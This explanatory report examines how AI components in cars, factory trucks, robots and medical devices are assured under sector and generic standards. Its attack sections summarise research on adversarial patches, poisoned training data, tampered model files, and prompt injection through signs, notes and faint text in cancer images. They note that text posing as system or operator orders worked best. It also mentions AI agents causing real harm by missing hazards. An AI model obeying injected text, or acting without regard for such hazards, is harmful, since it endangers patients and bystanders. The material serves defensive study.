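# Sector-specific assurance of AI components in larger products, and its effect on security

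## What does it mean to assure an AI component inside a larger product?

Sector-specific assurance is the practice of showing, under one industry's rules, that a product is safe and secure enough to use. Cars, medical devices, factory machines, aircraft and nuclear plants all have such rules. The rules matter for artificial intelligence because many AI models are used as parts of larger products. For example, a car may contain a model that finds pedestrians in the camera image, and the driver never deals with that model separately. An AI component is a trained model, together with the software that runs it, that performs one function inside a larger product. The industry's rules determine what evidence the maker must provide before anyone may use the product.

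Assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system meets stated safety or security claims. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal that draws on the US Defense Department's principles for AI, makes the top-level claim roughly that the system will do its job and create no unacceptable risks over its whole life, as long as people use it for the tasks and under the conditions it was meant for. This claim is about a whole system in a particular setting, and it can be true or false regardless of how good the model inside is.

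### A driverless truck

One example is a driverless truck that carries pallets around a factory where people also walk. A front camera sends images to a model that the maker trained on pictures of people. When the model detects a person ahead, the controller slows the truck or brakes. A laser scanner measures the distance to objects ahead, an emergency-stop button cuts the drive, and a radio link brings routes and software updates from the factory network.

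Most of what the example describes already exists. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (2026) describes a system for mobile warehouse robots that finds people with a single colour camera and estimates from the angle of each person's head whether they have noticed the robot. The example goes slightly beyond ordinary practice by letting a model trigger the brakes. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues write in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, that technical and legal obstacles still keep AI out of safety-critical settings. Their test case is a robot arm that stops when a person comes near, and they assume that the vehicles driving around it use non-AI means to stop for people.

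Nobody can judge whether the camera model is safe without knowing about the truck and where it operates. Suppose the model misses one person in a thousand. The truck carries twenty-five times as much kinetic energy at 1.5 metres per second as at 0.3, so the same miss can mean a broken leg at the higher speed and a nudge at the lower one. The miss does no harm if the laser scanner detects the person, and a fence that closes off the aisle prevents misses by keeping people out. If the truck's brakes are worn out, it will hit the person even if the model is flawless.

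The rules for these trucks have changed in the same direction. *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, compares the international standard with the European one before it. The European standard required person detection to "generate a signal" that let the brakes stop the truck. The international standard requires the truck to stop before it touches a stationary person, so an assessor must examine the brakes along with the sensor. The 2020 edition also ties speed to detection. When the truck has more than half a metre clear on both sides and ahead, it may travel at its rated speed while detection is active. With the same clearance but detection muted, it may travel at only 0.3 metres per second, and floor markings or extra warnings are required. The standard does not cover a person who steps sideways into the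 truck's path. A 2023 edition has since replaced the 2020 one and includes autonomous mobile robots and automated guided carts among the machines it covers (ISO, 2023).

Aviation works on the same principle. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function of a specific aircraft. They argue that because hazards lie in the environment, it makes no sense to talk about safety without one. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws the same lesson from the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which is that hazards should be looked for in the system as a whole, because components that each work as designed can still do harm in combination.

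### Hazards, evidence and integrity levels

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), uses the international standards bodies' definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. For the truck, the main hazard is a moving load in the same place as a person.

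Bloomfield and Rushby describe the traditional method in eight steps, using an autopilot as their example, and the steps apply easily enough to the truck. Engineers describe the environment (the hall, the floor, the loads, the people and their habits) and what the truck has to do in it. They search for hazards, write safety requirements such as stopping before contact, and check that those requirements cover every hazard they found. Then they specify how the truck will work, build it, and verify that it meets the requirements. The last step is the assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it, so that anyone who doubts the claim can see which evidence to challenge. For example, the truck's case might include the claim that it stops in time, supported by tests showing that the brakes halt it within a known distance at full load and that detection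 triggers them early enough.

Bloomfield and Rushby also claim that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the system against its requirements. They trace the accidents to an earlier stage, when the requirements failed to cover a hazard. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in one angle-of-attack sensor. If Bloomfield and Rushby are right, the hard part of assurance is understanding the environment a system operates in, and much of that knowledge is specific to an industry.

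That is the best reason for having sector-specific standards. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes "horizontal" (generic) standards, which cover a technology wherever it is used, from "vertical" (sector-specific) standards, which cover a single domain. IEC 61508, on safety functions in electronic systems, is generic. Sector-specific standards include ISO 26262 for road vehicles, DO-178C for aircraft software, IEC 61511 for process plants such as refineries, and ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks.

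Safety engineers grade each function in a product by how bad the result could be if it failed. The grade, generally called an integrity level, determines how strict the evidence for that function must be. Machinery standards call these grades performance levels and label them with letters. TÜV Rheinland reports that person detection and braking on a driverless truck need level d, while control of the parking brake needs only the lower level b. Even at level b, as Kurzidem and colleagues apply it, a function must fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours. Requirements for airliners are far stricter, and the makers must show that no catastrophic failure should be expected over the combined lives of all aircraft of that type. Higher levels can also require more independence between the people who build the system and those who verify it.

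### Why learned behaviour strains the method

With ordinary software, an assessor can trace each line of code back to the requirement that called for it, and each requirement forward to a test. For example, a requirement might state that the truck must brake if the scanner measures an object closer than two metres, and a programmer writes a few lines to do that. Code that matches no requirement is easy to spot, and somebody has to explain it or remove it.

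Nobody can trace a requirement such as "detect a crouching worker" to a particular part of the camera model, because training sets the model's behaviour in a mass of numerical weights. According to the National Academies, an ordinary component has a written specification, while a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. That set is always incomplete, since no one can photograph every person in every posture and light. Better drafting can't solve the problem because, as Kurzidem and colleagues observe, machine learning is useful in exactly the cases where nobody can write the specification down, such as defining precisely what makes something in an image a human. Their detector had trouble with a person bending to tie a shoe and a person carrying a large box, and it missed about a quarter of the people in a deliberately difficult set of test images. An assessor could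 not have discovered these weaknesses by reading the surrounding code.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, an AI component undermines two of the eight steps of assurance, specifying how the system works and verifying it. The early steps still work, because a factory hall is no harder to describe when the truck contains a neural network. They work less well for general-purpose models, which a developer builds for many uses and other companies then adapt. That developer does not know the hall, so whoever builds the truck has to find the hazards.

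Assurance is also harder when a component changes over time. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, with AI systems, which keep changing through retraining and new data. The paper is mainly about generative and frontier models, and the contrast matters less for a truck whose maker ships one fixed model. It matters again as soon as the maker wants to retrain that model on the people it missed.

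One response is to stop asking for proof about the model and instead treat it as an untrusted black box, surrounded by safeguards that engineers can justify. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this the "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI". The IET guide recommends a similar layer of fixed rules that keeps the component within safe limits, and Kurzidem and colleagues back up their detector with a conventional motion-detection program. This seems the most workable answer, though it is weakest where the truck needs it most. A speed limit is easy to check from outside, but checking whether the camera model missed a person requires some other way of finding people. A motion detector gives little information about a worker who stands still, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the checker may itself have to use AI.

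### What an attacker changes

Everything so far concerns accidents. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever its cause, but the engineers who developed the discipline focused on accidental causes. Railways needed signalling to prevent collisions. Interlocks, governors and autopilots followed, along with methods for reasoning about broken wires, worn parts, bad weather and tired operators. Security is protection against deliberate attack, and it developed separately, with its own standards and vocabulary. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) describes safety as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from its surroundings.

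By 2013, safety systems were running on ordinary computers and networks, and Bloomfield and colleagues were already calling their isolation a frequent myth. Safety engineers had long left attackers to others on the grounds that safety systems ran on purpose-built hardware with no connection to the outside. The truck's radio link is a typical example of such a connection.

An attacker does not change the hazards, such as the truck hitting a person, but does change the estimate of how likely they are. Suppose the camera model and the laser scanner each miss a person once in a thousand encounters, for unrelated reasons. Both then miss the same person about once in a million encounters, which is why engineers like independent barriers. But an intruder who gets into the controller that reads both sensors can switch off both responses at once, so the one-in-a-million estimate no longer applies.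 Integrity levels have the same problem, because a rate of dangerous failures over time makes sense for wear or chance but gives an assessor no figure for an attacker who can choose when to act, for example when the aisle is full.

An attacker can also cause harm without touching the model. University of York guidance on an autonomous vehicle notes that false data sent to its conventional route planner could crash it, and that someone could turn the emergency brake into a hazard by triggering it in the middle of a road junction.

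### Why an insecure system cannot be shown to be safe

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud subtitled their paper "If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe". The argument behind the subtitle is that an assurance case for safety rests on assumptions, such as that the software in the truck is the software the assessors tested, that the sensor readings come from the sensors, and that the barriers fail independently. An attacker with access can make any of these false. Unless the case also contains evidence that attackers cannot readily get such access, or cannot do much with it, its conclusion does not follow from its evidence.

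Zhao (2026) gives an example from cars in *此安全非彼安全*, an essay about the Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security. A carmaker claims to have a mitigation for every hazardous scenario it identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on a wireless update and installs software that shifts a threshold in the car's perception system. The safety claim fails even if the hazard analysis was excellent. Zhao worries that reviewers with one word for both problems will ask whether the hazard list is complete but never ask about the signature check.

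The argument is sound, but it shows only that a maker can't justify a claim of safety for an insecure product, which is less than the slogan suggests. An insecure truck that nobody attacks may run for twenty years without hurting anyone, even though its maker had no grounds for promising that. *Security-informed safety*, guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), states the point more carefully, calling a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it leaves out the effect of security. Security doesn't guarantee safety either, since a truck that no one can break into may still have a poor detector. Some security failures, such as a leak of the factory's delivery schedule, don't affect safety at all. The two aims can also conflict. Zhao points out that an emergency maintenance password, included for safety, is also a way in for attackers.

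The slogan also leaves open how much security is enough and how to argue for it. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network, found "little guidance" on how to structure a joint safety and security argument. The slogan's logic gives safety assessors a good reason to demand security evidence, but it doesn't establish that they do demand it or that products end up less vulnerable as a result.

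### Three ways to reduce vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to make a system do what it should not. "Reducing vulnerabilities" can mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Suppose the truck's controller accepts software updates without checking who sent them.

- Fewer flaws: a reviewer notices the missing check during design, and the maker never ships it.
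- Less harm from each flaw: the flaw ships, but a separate circuit caps the truck's speed and a contact bumper cuts the drive, so an intruder gains control of a slow truck that stops when it touches someone.
- Faster repair: the flaw ships, a researcher reports it, and the maker fixes every truck in a week instead of a year.

The risk is roughly a sum over all flaws, where each flaw adds the chance per day that someone exploits it, times the number of days it stays open, times the harm that one attack would do. Better design removes flaws from the sum, containment reduces the harm from each attack, and quick repair reduces the number of days. The formula overstates the benefit of better design, because attackers can choose which flaw to exploit. If ten flaws all lead to the same controller and the maker removes nine, an attacker can use the tenth, and the risk may hardly fall.

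The outcomes can also conflict. A separate mechanism that monitors the camera model limits the harm from a bad output, but it adds software that may have its own flaws. Certification can delay repairs. The assessors' evidence applies to the version they examined, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that it is tricky to show that a digital device is still equivalent to the evaluated one after "small" changes. A security patch is usually a small change. A maker who has to redo part of the assurance case before releasing one may sell trucks with fewer flaws but take longer to fix those that remain.

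## How can an AI component make the product around it vulnerable?

An attacker who wants to make the factory truck hit someone or stop working has six main routes. Some go through the camera model. Others go through the files, networks and computer around it, and most of those would exist even if the truck had no AI. The last route in the table applies only if the maker adds a language model, for example to read pallet labels.

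| Route | What the attacker needs | What fails in the truck | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sensor input | A place in the camera's view for an object, sticker or projection | Detection: the model misses a person, or reports one who isn't there | Retraining helps in part; other sensors and checks limit the harm |
| Poisoned training data | A way to slip examples into the training set | Detection, perhaps only in situations the attacker chose | Cleaning the data and retraining |
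| Tampered model file or library | Access to a supplier, or to the site the maker downloads from | Whatever the model does, and possibly the whole computer | A clean copy and a check on where it came from |
| Update channel | A missing signature check or a stolen signing key | Anything that software controls | A patch or new keys |
| Host computer | A connection to it and an unrepaired flaw | Detection, speed control and braking commands | A patch |
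| Hidden text instructions | Words placed where the language model will read them | Planning: the truck goes to the wrong place or drops its task | No complete repair; filters and limits on what the model controls |

### Which flaws a patch can fix

A patch usually fixes an ordinary software flaw. For example, if a truck's controller accepts updates from anyone, a programmer can add a signature check that blocks unauthorized updates without changing how the rest of the truck behaves.

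Flaws in a model rarely have such a fix. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered on purpose to cause a model error, such as a printed pattern that stops a detector from detecting the person wearing it. The maker has no faulty line to correct, but can retrain the model on examples of that pattern. Retraining can change the model's behaviour on all inputs, so the new version may resist this pattern but fail on a slightly different one, and detect workers in ordinary clothes less reliably.

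In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner trace a network's weaknesses either to its data and training ("nurture") or to the way neural networks work ("nature"). Better data can often fix the first kind. They suspect that the weakness to adversarial inputs is partly nature, which would make it much harder to remove. They also list six things to protect in a self-driving car's perception system. Three of these do not depend directly on the network's limitations: the computer that runs it, its configuration and calibration data, and the pipeline for training and updates.

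The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) sorts weaknesses in a similar way. It labels a weakness "AI" if it arises only because a model is present, and "software" if it would exist anyway. Of the 32 weaknesses listed, 11 are labelled only "AI", 6 only "software", and 15 both. The labels are rough (insider threats count as purely AI), and the list isn't ranked by seriousness. Still, about two thirds of the weaknesses are at least partly ones that security engineers already know how to handle.

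### The computer, the updates and the files

Attackers can often get into a product through the software around its AI model, without fooling the model. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports 38 vulnerabilities that researchers found in three consumer robots in about seven hours, using an AI security tool. All three robots had basic failures in checking who was giving them commands. One set of built-in login details gave access to at least 267 robots of the same make. The manufacturers declined to repair the flaws, and the researchers chose not to request entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so counts of CVE entries will miss all 38. Consumer robots are a poor guide to how many flaws a factory truck has, since the truck's maker works under stricter rules, but they do show how little skill an attack on the surrounding software may take.

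In a self-driving car, data from sensors and networks passes through many pieces of software before it affects the steering or brakes. According to *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a defect along that path may become a safety hazard if outside input can reach it. Reading the code doesn't establish whether outside input can reach a defect, so the number of suspected defects is a poor guide to how many an attacker could use.

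Controlling the update channel gives an attacker more power than exploiting any single defect. *CyberLLM* (2026) notes that carmakers are moving a growing share of vehicle functions into software that they update over the air. An attacker who controls that channel can replace the model, its thresholds or the braking code, possibly on every vehicle at once. The maker can't simply close the channel, because it also uses it to deliver repairs.

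Tampering can also happen before the maker receives the model. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology recounts that in July 2023, researchers at Mithril Security altered an open language model to give false information and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. This was a demonstration, but anyone could have downloaded the file and built it into a product. If many makers used the same altered model, all their products would have the flaw. A signature check can detect a file that was swapped in transit, but not one that was already bad when the supplier signed it.

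Data poisoning corrupts what a model learns, even though the model file is genuine. The US Food and Drug Administration also names it as a threat to medical devices. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a language model's training data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard benchmarks did not change, so an assessor who relied on those benchmarks would have passed the poisoned model. Alber and colleagues then built a filter that compares answers with a database of medical knowledge. The filter caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, but nearly one in five of its alarms was false.

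How easily an attacker can poison a model depends on where its training data comes from. Pavlitska and colleagues rate poisoning a driving model as highly feasible. That seems right for models trained on pictures or text from the open web, but the truck's maker may photograph its own volunteers in its own hall, in which case an outsider would have to break in to add anything.

### Changing what the camera sees

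An attacker who uses the sensor route needs no access to the truck's software, and sometimes no technical skill. *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, a blog post (Herger, 2026), describes people who jump in front of robotaxis to see what they will do. The vehicle's detector works correctly when it stops for them, but the passengers are still stuck.

Projected images exploit correct behaviour in a similar way. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes tests in which a projector adds false lane markings or obstacles to the scene. The model correctly detects what is projected. Retraining it to ignore such markings would risk making it ignore real ones.

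Other attacks exploit the model's own weaknesses. *Off the Rails* (2026) uses recorded drives and simulation to test printed patches against driving planners, the models that choose a car's path. On one recorded drive, the patch raised one planner's collision rate from 8.3% to 25.0% and the rates of two others from 16.7% to 33.3%. A single drive is a small sample, and the planners crashed often even without the patch.

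A better test, called closed-loop testing, lets each decision move the simulated car and change what it sees next. The car may swerve briefly and recover, or a small error may grow until the car hits something. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports about three to four additional collisions in such tests, though results varied by model and type of incident. Some attacks hid one failure by causing another, because the car was already off course. *AD$^2$* (2026) reports that closed-loop tests of complete driving systems are still rare.

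A second sensor adds less protection than the one-in-a-million estimate for the truck suggests, because that estimate assumed the camera and scanner would fail for unrelated reasons. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes a simulated attack that makes a car's camera and laser scanner report the same nonexistent object in the same place. Because the two sensors agree, the car's software assigns the object a higher confidence. A false obstacle would only stop the truck, but sudden braking on a motorway could cause a crash.

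### Do laboratory attacks work on production cars?

Most of these experiments attack a model or a research prototype. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried published attacks on four cars that people can buy, all of recent model years from leading US brands. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both.

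The team reproduced three attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the team designed the stickers against two publicly available detectors and hoped they would also work on the cars. The team tested each attack with each detector on five pairings of car and sign, which made 30 combinations, and tried each combination three times. Two combinations worked every time, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when attacks designed against one model were tried on another.

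Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars remembered a sign's type and position from when the camera recognised it until they had driven past. The researchers showed a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot, and the car still responded as though the sign were there. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the camera could recognise the sign, whereas a fake sign has to be recognised only once.

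If a product remembers a sign after detecting it once, hiding a real sign becomes harder and getting a fake one accepted becomes easier. Suppose an attack works with probability *p* at each of *n* independent moments. The chance of hiding a sign throughout is *p*ⁿ, and the chance of getting a fake sign accepted at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 50% and five moments, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success of the hiding attacks on six research models to account for this kind of memory, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. For one of the attack methods, faking a sign succeeded 64.2% of the time and hiding one 12.4%.

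Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks the team tried on it, and the car that was vulnerable to two of them did have memory. The researchers call memory one potential major factor and say they could not fully explain the results because the cars' software is closed.

The test was also narrow. The team drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, and the only attacks it tried on real cars were ones meant to hide a sign. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign, which does not necessarily cause an accident when a person is driving. The team estimated that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but it used the sales of whole brands after testing only one car model from each. Even so, this is the best evidence available,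 and it suggests that success against an AI model on its own poorly predicts success against a product.

### Text that a model treats as an order

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Because it also reads any words in the picture, a sign can act as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. The truck's person detector is immune to this because it only finds people and can't follow written instructions.

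Carmakers including Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Tesla have put language models into voice assistants (*DriveSafe*, 2026). An attacker who fools an assistant that only talks could mislead the driver but not steer the car. In research systems, the model also plans movement. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues placed misleading signs in view of several such systems (*CHAI*, 2025). In simulation, the signs worked in up to 81.8% of attempts on a driving model and up to 72.8% on a drone choosing where to land. On a real robotic vehicle, they worked in more than 87% of attempts. Success depended on the signs' appearance as well as their wording, and some plain signs failed. The attacker didn't need to touch the vehicle, but did need to test signs on the model beforehand and know the instructions its maker had given it.

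*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment. The researchers photographed a table with fruit, vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note, and asked three vision-language models to plan a robot arm's next move. They tested every combination of 21 notes (20 misleading and one harmless), three table layouts and three wordings of the command, ten times on each model, for 5,670 trials in all. Misleading notes diverted Gemini 2.5 Flash 29.4% of the time, GPT-4o 27.0% and Qwen3-VL-32B 5.0%. The harmless note never diverted any of them.

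Ordinary-looking labels also failed every time, while notes written to look like orders from the system, the operator or a safety authority worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in more than half of trials. The models' written reasoning helps explain the difference in their overall rates. GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1% of trials and followed it in 76.7% of those, or 27% of all trials. Qwen mentioned the note less often and followed it only 20.7% of the time.

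Simple defences helped a lot. An instruction to ignore text in the scene cut GPT-4o's rate to 6.7%, and a second check of each plan by the same model cut it to 4.1%. Blanking out all text before the model saw the picture stopped every attack, but that defence won't work for a truck that has to read pallet labels or a car that has to obey signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) includes a driving test in which an unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement, yet drove past a "Road Closed" sign when its instructions were to go forward. The model has to work out which text it should obey, and no filter on text alone can do that.

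Samarakoon and colleagues used still photographs and never moved an arm, so a speed limit or collision sensor could not have intervened. The models were also well behind the best available when the results appeared. The exact rates will soon be out of date, but the problem of deciding which text to trust will probably remain.

### Hidden instructions in medical images

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four general-purpose models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included scans, endoscopy pictures, skin photographs and tissue slides. Across 594 attacks, the researchers added instructions to report that the organ looked healthy, sometimes in print too small or faint for a person to notice easily.

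| Model | Lesions missed without attack | Lesions missed with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Even without an attack, the models missed between a sixth and two fifths of visible cancers (left-hand column), which makes them unfit for diagnosis anyway, and none was an approved medical device. Clusmann and colleagues also tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the answer. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, with the ethical instructions lowering the attack's success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. They call the problem "not easily fixable" because the model follows the attacker's instruction as it would any other.

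False text in surgical video can also mislead AI models. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 surgical clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a forgotten sponge. When false text stayed on screen for the whole clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL. Text that appeared only briefly reduced accuracy less.

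Here the attacker needs more than a printed sign. Zhang and colleagues think the most likely way in is the connection between the endoscopy equipment and the model. Someone who controls that connection could also freeze or replace the picture. Hidden text takes less effort and may be harder to notice, but the attacker must still break in first, and ordinary network security can prevent that. For cancer images, the way in may be an outside imaging provider or a disc that a patient brings in.

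### How much comes from real incidents?

There is very little evidence of real attacks on AI components in products. The best-documented attacks on models in cars, robots and medical devices are demonstrations by researchers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology collected 23 case studies of attacks on AI, but these mix real events with proofs of concept, and the department names the scarcity of real cases as a limitation of its work.

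Large incident collections fill less of this gap than their size suggests. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses only 342 reports of harm, alongside 6,297 records from vulnerability databases, which show that someone found a flaw but not that anyone used it in an attack. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but it covers harms from AI whether or not anyone attacked the system.

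Software agents are language models that act through other programs, for example by deleting files or sending payments. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 incidents in which such agents were involved in real harm, and 62 of them had no attacker. In those 62, the agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a database shared with the live site. Defences against prompt injection look for injected instructions, so they would not have caught these cases. These agents are only a rough guide to trucks and scanners, but it would be surprising if attacks made up a much larger share of incidents there, since attacking a physical product usually means being near it or breaking into its network.

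The other possibility is that attacks happen and nobody recognises them. Burbano and colleagues note that an attacker can remove a misleading sign afterwards. If the truck hits someone, investigators will find that its detector missed a person, which detectors also do when nobody is attacking them. They won't be able to tell an attack from an ordinary error unless the maker kept the camera images from those seconds.

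## How do sector-specific rules differ from generic AI standards?

The maker of the factory truck has to follow the rules for driverless trucks and may also follow generic documents written for AI in any industry. Four of these generic documents are relevant to the security of the truck's camera model.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how a company manages its work on AI. The company must assign responsibilities, assess risks, monitor results and correct what goes wrong, and an auditor checks that it does. The standard doesn't require anyone to test the product that contains the AI, such as a truck. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) splits the standard into 159 audit questions and points out that passing the audit doesn't certify any product as safe or secure.

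The researchers tried their questions on an invented company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles. The company met 89.9% of the audit items. They then scored how well each practice worked, for example whether staff carried it out consistently and whether anyone monitored it. Only 34.3% of the items the company had met reached the high-assurance category, and the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% when they changed the definition. The example illustrates how a company can have the right procedures and still carry out many of them weakly, but it doesn't show how real fleets would score.

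An accident in October 2023 shows another limit of such audits. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped, then began pulling over with the pedestrian still underneath. Surve and colleagues trace the failure to several parts of the system: the car lost track of the pedestrian's position, its software chose an unsafe manoeuvre, and remote staff could not step in before it ended. An auditor might find that a company reviews its risks too rarely, but that finding wouldn't identify which of those parts needs work.

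The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance. It groups risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A company lists what could go wrong with its system, decides how to measure it, and acts on the results. The company itself decides how much risk to accept.

ETSI EN 304 223, from one of Europe's three official standards bodies, deals only with security. It is based on a UK government code of practice, and its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. For example, developers have to analyse threats, record where training data came from, and publish cryptographic hashes of the models they share. The truck's maker could use a hash to check that a downloaded model file is the one its developer released.

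Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is law but doesn't apply to products yet. It requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no minimum accuracy or resistance to attack. The maker must declare how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models and adversarial inputs.

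### Comparing them with sector rules

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | ETSI EN 304 223 | AI Act, Article 15 | Typical sector rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | The company's management of AI | Whatever the company chooses | An AI model or system, and how people build and run it | One high-risk AI system | The whole product in its setting |
| Performance threshold | None | The company sets its own | None for accuracy | An "appropriate" level | Often a number, such as a failure rate |
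| Assumed attacker | The company decides | Examples of attacks only | Someone who poisons data, tampers with models or injects instructions | An outsider who exploits weaknesses, including ones specific to AI | None in many safety standards; security standards require a threat analysis |
| Harm if the component fails | Part of the company's own risk assessment | Part of the company's own risk assessment | Part of the company's own risk assessment | Helps decide whether Article 15 applies | Sets how strict the evidence must be |
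| Who approves | A private certifier, if the company wants a certificate | Nobody | Nobody, unless a customer or a law requires it | The maker or an outside body | A regulator, an outside body or the maker |
| Power to recall | None | None | None | Yes, for public authorities | Yes, for public authorities |

Sector rules differ from generic AI standards mainly in tying the required evidence to the harm a failure could cause. For instance, person detection on the truck needs performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. None of the four generic documents sets such a limit for any product.

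The generic documents are often more specific about attackers than the sector rules are. Performance level d covers worn parts and chance faults, and the truck standard's rule about stopping before contact concerns a stationary person, not one holding up a printed pattern designed to fool the detector. A maker could meet both requirements without considering poisoned training data, which ETSI EN 304 223 and Article 15 list explicitly. Some industries have separate security standards that require a threat analysis, but the analysis will cover attacks on the model only if the analysts think of them.

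Sector rules don't always involve an outside check, either. Aircraft makers need a regulator's approval, but many European machine makers assess their own products against a standard and sign their own declaration of conformity. The authorities can still order a dangerous machine off the market. A certifier who finds that the truck's maker no longer meets ISO/IEC 42001 can only withdraw the certificate, which doesn't take the trucks out of use.

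### Generic methods with sector thresholds

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) argues that generic standards can't supply meaningful thresholds, however well drafted, because AI is usually a component and how much error is tolerable depends on the system around it. A miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in software that helps doctors diagnose disease. Logs that are detailed enough for a shop's chatbot wouldn't be enough to reconstruct what a police system did.

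The same model may need different thresholds in different places, even within one industry. Suppose a diagnostic model correctly flags 95% of ill people and correctly clears 95% of healthy ones. In a group of 10,000 where 1% are ill, it raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about one alarm in six is right. If 10% are ill, it raises 950 correct alarms and 450 false ones, so about two in three are right. A hospital might accept the second result but reject the first. Bisconti and Galisai's example of a medical threshold accordingly sets minimum detection rates for stated ranges of how common the disease is.

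One proposal divides the rules into two layers. A generic standard defines the tests, the steps a company must follow and the form the evidence takes. A profile for each sector then sets the thresholds and operating conditions. For example, the generic standard could describe how to test a model on inputs unlike its training data, while the clinical and rail profiles each set their own passing score. Laboratories could then use the same tools and skills across industries.

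Generic AI standards are already hard to write because the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so two laboratories may get different results without either having made a mistake. Bisconti and Galisai suggest calling a test reproducible if the property it measures, such as the miss rate, stays stable when laboratories vary the conditions in a controlled way. They also want laboratories to report how much their results varied.

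The argument is convincing for accuracy but needs adjusting for security. Some security requirements are pass/fail and need no sector threshold. For example, a controller should check the signature on an update whether it is in a truck or an infusion pump. Resistance to adversarial inputs does need a threshold, but a person detector's ordinary miss rate is the wrong one because it averages over people who aren't trying to fool the detector. A detector that misses one person in a thousand may miss nearly everyone who wears a particular pattern. A profile would therefore also have to specify the attacker, including what they know about the model and how many attempts they get. Bisconti and Galisai recommend adversarial testing by an independent team, but their clinical example has thresholds only for accuracy and for how well the model's confidence matches its results.

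The two layers of rules are also overseen by two groups of officials. Bisconti and Galisai warn of gaps where "each authority assumes that the other is responsible" for a control. For example, a machinery inspector and a digital regulator might each assume that the other had checked where the truck's model file came from. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that the authorities cooperate and train in each other's subjects.

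### An audit of three generic frameworks

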